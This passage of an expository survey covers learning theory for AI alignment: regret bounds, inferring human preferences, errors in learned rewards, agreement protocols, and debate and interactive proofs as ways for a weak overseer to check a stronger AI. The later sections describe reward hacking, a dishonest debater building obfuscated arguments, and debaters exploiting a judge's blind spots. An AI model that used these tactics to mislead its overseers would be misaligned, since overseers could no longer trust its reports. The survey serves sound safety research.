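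A block that leads to an enlargement may lose up to about n units of reward. Any other block loses about √n, because random variation makes an average over n rounds uncertain by about 1/√n. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is about n + T/√n, which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 rounds give a regret of around 20,000. The second version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as it has enough evidence, which reduces the growth to √T. (The paper credits this improvement to an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes.)

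Finding the best action becomes NP-hard in small extensions of this case, even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. One extension replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, which is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, such as which symptoms a patient has. Another lets the actions form a general shape with flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which this planning problem is easy but learning is hard. Finite lists of outcomes are so common that the hardness of the simplex case seriously limits what the current theory can offer a real agent.

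### Predicting a set of possibilities

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities or rewards. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for every case, and the learner also predicts a set. Its prediction α for a case x with observed label y is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The predicted set must contain the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the bit example, {0} is the right prediction for even bits, and {0, 1} is always correct for odd bits. Predicting {0} for an odd bit is a mistake if the bit is 1. Predicting {0, 1} for an even bit is also a mistake, but the learner gets no sign of it, because the bit that appears is in its set.

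In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either has a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that in this setting it can also grow as √N, up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose any case can have the label 0 or 1, except for one unknown case that always has the label 1. A learner that always predicts {0, 1} will be wrong every time that case appears, and one that predicts {1} for every new case will be wrong whenever a new case has the label 0.

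A compromise works much better. Over a million rounds, the learner can predict {0, 1} the first 1,000 times it sees a case, then switch to {1} if the label has always been 1, and switch back for good if a 0 appears. It makes at most 1,000 mistakes on the special case. Each of the other cases can cause one mistake, but only after it has appeared 1,000 times, so there are at most 1,000 of these mistakes too. Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000 mistakes in total.

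This lack of feedback can also lead to more mistakes when the hypothesis class is finite. With a million hypotheses of the kind just described, an adversary with a trillion rounds can force the learner to make 999,999 mistakes, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most 20 on a million ordinary rules.

The theory still assumes that one of the set-valued hypotheses is true. Kosoy reports that early attempts to remove this assumption suggest the classical methods don't work here. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines an agnostic version of a related problem, in which a case can have several correct labels but the learner needs to name only one. Computing time is another obstacle, because one of Kosoy's two algorithms keeps a separate score for every hypothesis the data haven't ruled out.

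### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

An agent that always plans for the worst case might never do anything useful. If its hypothesis allows every action to end in disaster, all actions have the same worst-case value, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which takes the worst case over many models, has a similar weakness.

The algorithms for bandits with sets are less cautious than this because they assume the worst only within a hypothesis. When choosing between hypotheses, they are optimistic and act on the one with the highest guaranteed reward until the evidence contradicts it. Appel and Kosoy add that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class also benefits from a favorable environment. Its average reward is close to or exceeds the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis. If all the bits are 0, and "all bits are 0" is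 one of the agent's hypotheses, it will learn to earn nearly 1 per bit instead of 0.75.

This reply works only if the agent has the stronger hypothesis. Suppose 90 per cent of the odd bits are 1, but none of the agent's hypotheses constrains the odd bits. The agent could earn 0.95 per bit by guessing 1 for every odd bit, but its regret is zero as long as it earns at least 0.75. Over a million bits, it could miss 200,000 units of reward without violating its guarantee. One can add hypotheses about the odd bits, but a larger class takes longer to learn and may make planning intractable. Kosoy acknowledges that assuming so little about the environment requires this weaker notion of regret.

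## How much information does it take to learn what people want?

So far the agent has either known how its reward works or had someone to imitate. If the reward is supposed to be whatever people want, the agent has to learn the reward function too, and a simple counting argument gives an upper bound on how quickly it can do so.

Suppose there are 2^50 candidate reward functions, about 1.1 quadrillion, and the agent asks a person yes-or-no questions. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k answers. If k is less than 50, at least two candidates produce the same sequence, so the agent can't tell them apart. Fifty answers are enough if every question splits the remaining candidates in half.

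Noise raises the number. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 1/4 this is about 0.19 bits, so the agent needs at least 265 answers or so to find the right candidate with 99.9 per cent confidence. If 40 per cent of the answers are wrong, it needs about 1,720.

Badly chosen questions can slow learning more than noisy answers do. If the answer would be yes under only one in 1,000 of the remaining candidates, it provides about 0.011 bits on average, and the agent needs about 4,400 such questions. If the agent asks about the candidates one at a time, the search is as slow as guessing a password.

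Still, these numbers are manageable. By the counting bound for PAC learning, correct answers to 4,157 randomly chosen questions are enough to predict 99 per cent of the person's answers to further such questions. Even if a description of someone's values took a million bits, a person who answered a well-chosen question every five seconds could supply them in 58 days, and people have already written a great deal about what they want. But this assumes that the agent knows how the answers depend on the reward function.

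### Goals and mistakes

People forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

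Suppose a commuter takes the slower of two roads to work every day. She may enjoy the slow road and choose well. She may dislike it and always choose the worse option by her own standards. Or she may take it out of habit, regardless of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same behaviour every future morning.

This works for any policy and any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. The agent in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows the person's whole policy, so it can't learn anything by observing her further. Asking her doesn't automatically help either, since her answers are behaviour too. The agent can infer her goals from them only if it assumes something about how she produces them, for example that she is honest and knows what she wants.

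The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is an example.

Learners usually escape no-free-lunch results by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra instructions turn π into any of them:

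- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does.

A reasonable planner-reward pair also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. If the policy takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair might take 1,000,100 and the reasonable one 1,010,000. A simplicity prior would then favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^9,900. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits, so a person's goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

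Parts of this argument are informal. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived programming language the reasonable pair could be the shortest of all. They argue that any reasonable language can briefly express the few operations involved, but there is no settled definition of a "reasonable" language.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an agent needs normative assumptions to learn what people want. These are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation can't supply. The paper notes that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

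### Scoring a goal by how well someone achieves it

Kosoy's answer in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is to stop looking for the simplest pair and to measure agency instead. Roughly, a system is an agent with goal U if it achieves U much better than one would expect from the length of U's description. In outline, one draws policies at random from a simplicity prior and calculates

score(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U as π] − K(U),

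where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The goals to attribute to the system are those with high scores.

This gives the degenerate pairs low scores. Every policy does equally well on a reward of zero, so the first term is zero. The goal "do exactly what this person does" is very hard to achieve by chance, but it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so the two terms nearly cancel. If the goal is the opposite of what the person pursues, nearly every policy does at least as well as hers, and the score is negative. If her actual goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and only a 2^−5,000 share of random policies do as well as she does, its score is 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000.

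The measure doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the kind of assumption they call for, in this case that people are fairly good at getting what they want. It can still go wrong when people fail systematically. Suppose someone wants to be healthy but smokes. Adding a taste for cigarettes to the goal might take 20 more bits, while the share of policies that do as well as the smoker's falls to 2^−5,100. The new goal's score is 4,080, so according to the measure, the person wants to smoke. That may be true of only some of the smokers who behave this way. The score is also uncomputable, so a learner would have to approximate it.

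### A small error in the reward function

Even if the agent gets past these problems and learns a reward function that is nearly right, a policy trained on it isn't guaranteed to have low regret, as Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training data, relative to the range of the true reward.

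For a counterexample, take a chatbot that gives one answer to each question. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5. One harmful answer has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, and it makes up one in 1,000 of the answers in the data. The learned and true rewards match on all other answers, so the average difference between them is 0.001. Dividing by the range of the true reward, 0.5, gives an error of 0.002. Yet a policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the harmful answer every time. This is distribution shift again, but here it is caused by training, which searches for answers whose learned reward is too high.

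The general condition is that some policy has high regret and rarely appears in the data. If the situations and actions this policy produces have a total probability below ε in the data, then a learned reward function can have an error of at most ε and still make the policy optimal.

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the chatbot before this stage of training, but Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even then. With the usual penalty, the best policy's probability of giving each answer is the reference probability times e^(learned reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 times, the trained policy gives it 13 per cent of the time when β = 0.1 and 96 per cent when β = 0.05.

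There are also positive results. If the data give every action in every state some positive probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. For a single choice this is easy to show. Let d be the probability of the rarest answer in the data. The regret is at most the error on the best answer plus the error on the chosen one, and each of these counts toward the average with weight at least d, so

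regret ≤ ε/d.

With 1,000 equally common answers, an average error of 0.0001 keeps the regret below 0.1. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word answers, and the same guarantee then requires an error below 10^−401. Fluri and colleagues also show that a set of linear inequalities describes exactly which data distributions are safe, but writing down those inequalities requires knowing the true reward function.

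These are worst cases over every learned reward function with a given error, and training may not produce the bad ones. A developer can also collect ratings of the trained policy's answers and train again. But the theorem shows that a low test error alone is not enough to conclude that the policy is good.

### Agreement as a conversation

An AI system may not need to learn a person's whole reward function. It might be enough for the system and the person to agree on how good a particular plan is, which can take far less communication. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

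Suppose a plan's value is (2x + y)/3, where x and y are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Alice knows that x = 1, so her estimate is 5/6. Bob knows that y = 0, so his is 1/3. When Alice announces 5/6, Bob can tell that x = 1 and changes his estimate to 2/3. When he announces 2/3, Alice can tell that y = 0 and changes hers to 2/3 as well.

When the agents' knowledge is more complicated, an estimate doesn't reveal everything it is based on, so the exchange may take many rounds. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves that for any quantity between 0 and 1, 1/(δε²) messages are enough for the two estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ over the shared prior. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is 1,000 messages, however much the agents know. Aaronson had expected that agreement could take absurdly long, and that this might explain why honest, rational people disagree.

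The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and forms a new one, the average square of his new estimate is larger than the average square of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each step raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

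The messages can be short. The same bound holds, with a larger constant, if each agent says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an observer who has heard the whole conversation. As a lower bound, Aaronson could prove only that some problems require about log(1/ε) bits.

This is consistent with the 50-answer bound, because Alice and Bob agree about one number, and Bob may still know very little about Alice's evidence or preferences.

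Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two agents who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 would agree immediately. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is approximately correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who talk until they agree on the best action, and finds that the value of the action they choose can fall exponentially as the communication complexity of the problem grows.

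### Many people and many objectives

A common prior is a strong assumption for two people, and a stronger one for a person and a machine. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption and extends the problem to N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of a task. The agents broadcast messages and update on them. They succeed if, for each objective, each pair of agents ends up with estimates within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. The prior distance ν measures how much the agents' beliefs would have to change for them to share a prior.

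The table gives Nayebi's bounds, ignoring constants. The first three rows are lower limits for different kinds of protocol, and the last is what Nayebi's own protocol achieves.

| Protocol | Communication |
|---|---|
| Any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| The agents' final beliefs are closer together than their priors, by a set margin | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| The agents first construct a common prior, and no single bit changes their beliefs very much | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
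| Nayebi's protocol | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

In the first stage of Nayebi's protocol, the agents exchange estimates and use them to rule out states until their beliefs are consistent with a common prior. This stage takes about N²D messages for each objective. In the second stage, they follow Aaronson's procedure.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, whatever the agents' computing power. That holds if the number of objectives is exponentially large, but the general lower bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. For a million objectives, two agents and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 13 million bits. A person answering one yes-or-no question every five seconds would need about a year without a break to supply half of them. This would be laborious but possible, and many people could share the work.

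The lower bounds also apply only to the hardest objectives and priors. If people's objectives overlap, so that agreeing on one settles much of another, learning what they want can take far less information.

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds for the third kind of protocol as closely matched, up to an additive polynomial term. That term can be very large. With 10 objectives, five agents, a million states and ε = δ = 0.1, it is 780 billion messages, while the part that depends on D is 250 million.

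How much D matters may also depend on the method. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with weaker conditions on how well calibrated each side's predictions are. Its bounds depend on the required accuracy but not on how complicated the problem is. Its method doesn't construct a common prior, so Nayebi's third bound doesn't apply to it.

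### Agents with limited computing time

Aaronson and Nayebi both consider agents that can't compute exact estimates. These agents can evaluate an objective in a given state and draw samples from one another's beliefs. They add random noise to their messages to hide small errors. The aim is a conversation that an outside observer couldn't distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians.

The number of steps in Aaronson's procedure is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶) but doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Without a common prior, Nayebi's bound is exponential in D as well. Even for two agents with a common prior and one objective, with every tolerance set to 1/2, the formula gives about 10^(10^13) steps.

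That number is a proven upper bound on the steps needed, and a better procedure might need far fewer. Aaronson expected that both his procedure and its analysis could be improved considerably.

Nayebi gives a lower bound for protocols that rely on sampling in this way. If two agents disagree only about a state with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to find it. For a state with probability e^−50, that is about 5 × 10^21 samples. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

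The theorem shows that sampling misses rare states. For this to lead to reward hacking, a system must also seek out the states where its reward function is wrong. Fluri and colleagues' counterexample shows how training can produce such a system. Consistent with both results, Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

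### Objections to the agreement model

The most obvious of the objections Nayebi discusses is that neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians who exchange clear messages. Nayebi replies that the model is a best case, so anything hard for ideal agents will be at least as hard for real ones. This is fair about the agents' abilities, but the lower bounds also assume the least favourable objectives, and real objectives may be easier.

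In an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) addresses the objection that people tend to stick to their beliefs, which could prevent agreement. He answers that the AI system is supposed to align with something the person already prefers, so the person has a reason to cooperate. But the formal criterion is symmetric, so a system that persuaded the person to accept its own estimate would also satisfy it.

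The same version defines safety relative to people's preferences because there is no accepted absolute definition. A person only has to evaluate an objective in particular cases, not describe it. This makes the framework flexible, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because somebody still has to decide which evaluations reflect what the person wants and which are mistakes.

Another objection is that people disagree all the time and civilization survives. Nayebi replies that different tasks need different levels of agreement (making a sandwich needs much less than running a nuclear power plant), and that people should hold a technology they deliberately create to a higher standard than they hold each other. Policymakers would have to set the required levels of agreement.

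Nayebi also suggests ways to reduce these requirements. One is to agree on a small set of objectives, and Nayebi has proposed such a set for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. Another is to exploit the structure of the agents' beliefs. If a task involves 50 independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2^50 joint states, but an agent that learns some of the facts can sample the rest in about 50 steps. Nayebi doubts that any real problem divides into fully independent facts, and leaves open which important problems have enough structure for this approach to help.

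## What can a limited overseer verify about a stronger system?

The agents in the agreement theorems report their estimates honestly, which an overseer can't expect from a system it doesn't trust. Interactive proofs, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s, don't assume honesty. A verifier, which can toss coins but is limited to polynomial time, questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

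Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems a verifier can settle this way are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. They include the two-player formula game from earlier, which the verifier has no known way to solve alone.

### Questioning a single prover

The method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clauses of the earlier formula, (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r), become p + q − pq, 1 − p + pr and 1 − qr. Their product is 1 for an assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, so summing it over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is two.

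Suppose a prover claims that there are three. The verifier asks for the total over q and r, written as a polynomial in p. The true answer is 1 + p − p², which equals 1 at both p = 0 and p = 1. To support the claim, the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, such as 1 + 2p − p². Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. The verifier picks a random value for p from about a million possibilities, working modulo a prime of that size, and the false polynomial is almost certainly wrong there. At p = 5, for example, it gives −14 instead of −19.

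The prover now has to justify the value −14, and the verifier repeats the procedure for q and r. Every variable then has a value, so the verifier can calculate the product itself and compare it with the prover's final claim. The prover's original false claim goes undetected at most about six times in a million.

With 100 variables, the total covers 2^100 assignments, but the verifier needs only 100 short polynomials and a prime larger than 2^100. A prover can use this method to show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, even though nobody knows a short certificate for that in general. The proof of Shamir's theorem adds a technique that keeps the polynomials short for games in which two players alternate moves.

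The interactive proof behind IP = PSPACE depends on putting numbers such as 5 into an expression designed for 0s and 1s. A person can judge whether a passage in a contract is fair, but her judgement is not defined for an input of 5. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box, and human judgement is such a black box.

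### Two provers who disagree

Adding a second prover with the opposite interest avoids this problem. A game of 40 moves with two choices at each move has 2^40 possible endings, about 10^12, and the winner under perfect play depends on the whole tree. But if two perfect players play the game once, whichever player has a winning strategy will use it, so a judge can identify the winner by following one path of 40 moves and scoring the final position.

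*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most useful true things. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every consideration about every destination.

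"AI safety via debate" studies what a limited human judge could verify in principle by replacing the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and letting the debaters compute without limit.

| What the judge hears | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P |
| An answer from one system | NP |
| An answer and one reply | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n of statements | ΣₙP |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE |

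Σ₂P contains questions of the form "is there a proposal that no reply refutes?", and each further statement adds another "is there" or "for every". The result in the last row is nearly the definition of PSPACE, so it still holds if the judge has to ask a person something before scoring the final position.

Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a very large calculation. There are about 41.2 billion primes below 2^40. If Alice claims 42 billion, she must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts will be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after 40 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

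Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical claim.

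### When the honest side has to compute too much

For 400-bit numbers, the best cited counting method takes about 2^200 steps, so an honest Alice couldn't work out the count, and an honest Bob couldn't tell which half of a false count was wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, which AI systems don't have.

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest side to win using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole computation, including every human judgement it relies on. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The judge can also cross-examine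 a debater by questioning separate copies that can't see each other's answers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge also needs to read very little, at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. For about a million gates, the judge needs 20 bits to find the gate Bob has picked and three to check it. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for everything that debate can efficiently decide about n-bit inputs. However, these results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

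People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that are partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she judges it badly flawed. She has to state the probability that a person would agree, for example 3/4. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

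Errors too small to detect could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a stability condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the judgements by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. If the computation meets this condition, the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of human judgements grows as K².

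Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 independent judgements are all yes. If each is 99.9 per cent likely to be yes, the plan passes 37 per cent of the time, but at 99.8 per cent it passes only 13.5 per cent of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement's probability therefore lowers the pass rate by about 23 percentage points, so K is at least 230, and K² is far more than the 1,000 judgements the debate was supposed to save. If the plan instead passes when a majority of the judgements are yes, and each is 90 per cent likely to be yes, K is below 2.5.

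A constant can still be large. For K = 1, the judge in the protocol as printed collects about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

The more serious restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. She may come up with the plan herself, as long as she justifies it with such an argument. A powerful system may have learned things for which no argument of feasible length exists.

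### Errors that nobody can locate

Debates that split a claim into parts, like the one about primes, don't require writing everything out, but they are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which everyone knows there is an error but no participant can find it.

Let N be the product of two secret 200-digit primes, and suppose that one debater, Alice, claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of N. She and her opponent, Bob, can both run a fast test that shows N isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ranges contains a factor, but he would have to factor N to say which. If he guesses a range, and guesses again each time Alice splits the chosen range into ten, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10^200.

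Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments. According to UK AISI, honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some of these games, so theory doesn't predict that training on them will produce even approximately honest systems.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the error. He only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can answer directly. Along the way, Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

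Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing from an error she can't locate.

This makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can express a little doubt about each of many true subclaims. The theorem therefore assumes that her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong.

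For example, suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Her claim fails only if at least 50 of the 200 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 200ε, so the chance of 50 or more is at most 4ε. This bound holds even if the errors tend to occur together, so the argument has ρ = 4. A proof with 200 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 200.

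With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim and argues stably earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For a prover who gives the right answer to a fraction f of the original questions, some estimator keeps the average reward to at most

f/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. To earn the full reward, the prover therefore has to be right about nearly all the questions. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, so instability costs usefulness but not safety. The guarantee is still an average, and it doesn't rule out strategically placed failures.

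How much computing power the estimator needs is less reassuring. With q subclaims per round and questions of length n, the bound is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η².

With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, the reward for honesty is 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10^20 times n, and each unit may include a query to the prover. Two subclaims per round would give a far smaller result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a fixed small number, and the formula is only an upper bound. Their proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The construction uses the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way.

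The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected the definition. The July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

Whether real arguments are stable is an open question. UK AISI expects most to have at least one weak point, such as an initial interpretation of the question that, if wrong, ruins the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this notion of stability under its mathematical name, fractional block sensitivity.

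### What work from 2026 says about the assumptions

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that we can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and assume the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgements change.

In one of their protocols, the prover starts by committing to all the judgements, sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of them. It then proves that the computation follows from those judgements. The verifier picks 2/ε of them at random and asks people to check them. With ε = 1 per cent, the verifier needs 200 checks, whether the computation uses 10,000 judgements or a billion. If more than 1 per cent of the judgements are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is at most 13.5 per cent, and repetition lowers it.

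Robustness plays much the same role here as stability does in debate. With a single prover, some assumption like this is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for every computation that uses a black box, because if the result depended on every judgement, a verifier would have to check them all. This protocol also assumes that a cheating prover can't break the cryptography. Nobody has yet tested which realistic tasks are robust enough.

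A verifier may be able to certify an answer that a system can't learn to produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the PSPACE results on these grounds and argues that learning should be at the centre of the theory. Noisy parity has a similar gap between checking an answer and finding one.

Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single system. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy is closer than debate to how people use AI systems now, since they usually question one model.

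How much debate helps seems to depend heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 200 debates in which one system defended a true statement and another a false one, for three turns each. The debates helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges, but it also describes earlier tests of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. In those tests, debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system.

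None of this shows that training on debate makes systems honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives more direct evidence, because it trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, but accuracy levelled off below that achieved by training against known correct answers. Learning to persuade the judge of the true solution was considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. The paper predicts that, with current models and protocols, debaters will eventually hack the judge unless the developer restricts them. This counts against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for judges like these. The results could differ for debates about value judgements.

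### What is the statement to be verified?

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team hoped that theorems like IP = PSPACE would show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. The obvious difficulty, according to Aaronson, is that the theorems require a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically. He suggests that finding such a statement may be 90 per cent of the problem, though he still hopes the approach will lead somewhere.

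The best reply is that debate doesn't need a formal definition of "nice", because its theorems allow human judgment to be a black box. A person answers small questions, and no one has to write down the rule behind the answers. The judge verifies that a person who examined every step of an argument would accept it. One can also aim for less than niceness, as UK AISI does by starting with honesty. Honesty is easier to define, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm.

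This only partly answers the objection. Somebody still has to choose the question, and a careful person's acceptance has to be a good guide to what is true or safe. Chen and colleagues also leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to do, since their verifier must already have a procedure for the prover to carry out.

Even a correct debate protocol can certify a false answer if people reliably misjudge some type of question, because a debater can steer the argument toward questions of that type. One idea at UK AISI is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown small share of questions, and to have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that scale could change the result.

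## Can a trained network be explained or checked efficiently?

In a debate or an interactive proof, an overseer learns about a system only from its answers. A developer also has the network itself, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine its output for every input. The most thorough safety check would use the weights to find out whether any input makes the network produce a bad output.

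This question is NP-hard, because even a small network can compute a logical formula. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With this operation, ReLU for short, one can write (p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r) as

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − r) − ReLU(q + r − 1),

with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each ReLU term is 1 if its clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A clause with three entries also fits into a single unit, so a fast method that could tell, for every network, whether some input of 0s and 1s makes it output 1 would also solve the NP-hard version of satisfiability.

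A bad input would be a short certificate that the network is unsafe. Nobody knows a general form of short certificate showing that a network has no bad inputs, just as nobody knows one showing that a formula is unsatisfiable.

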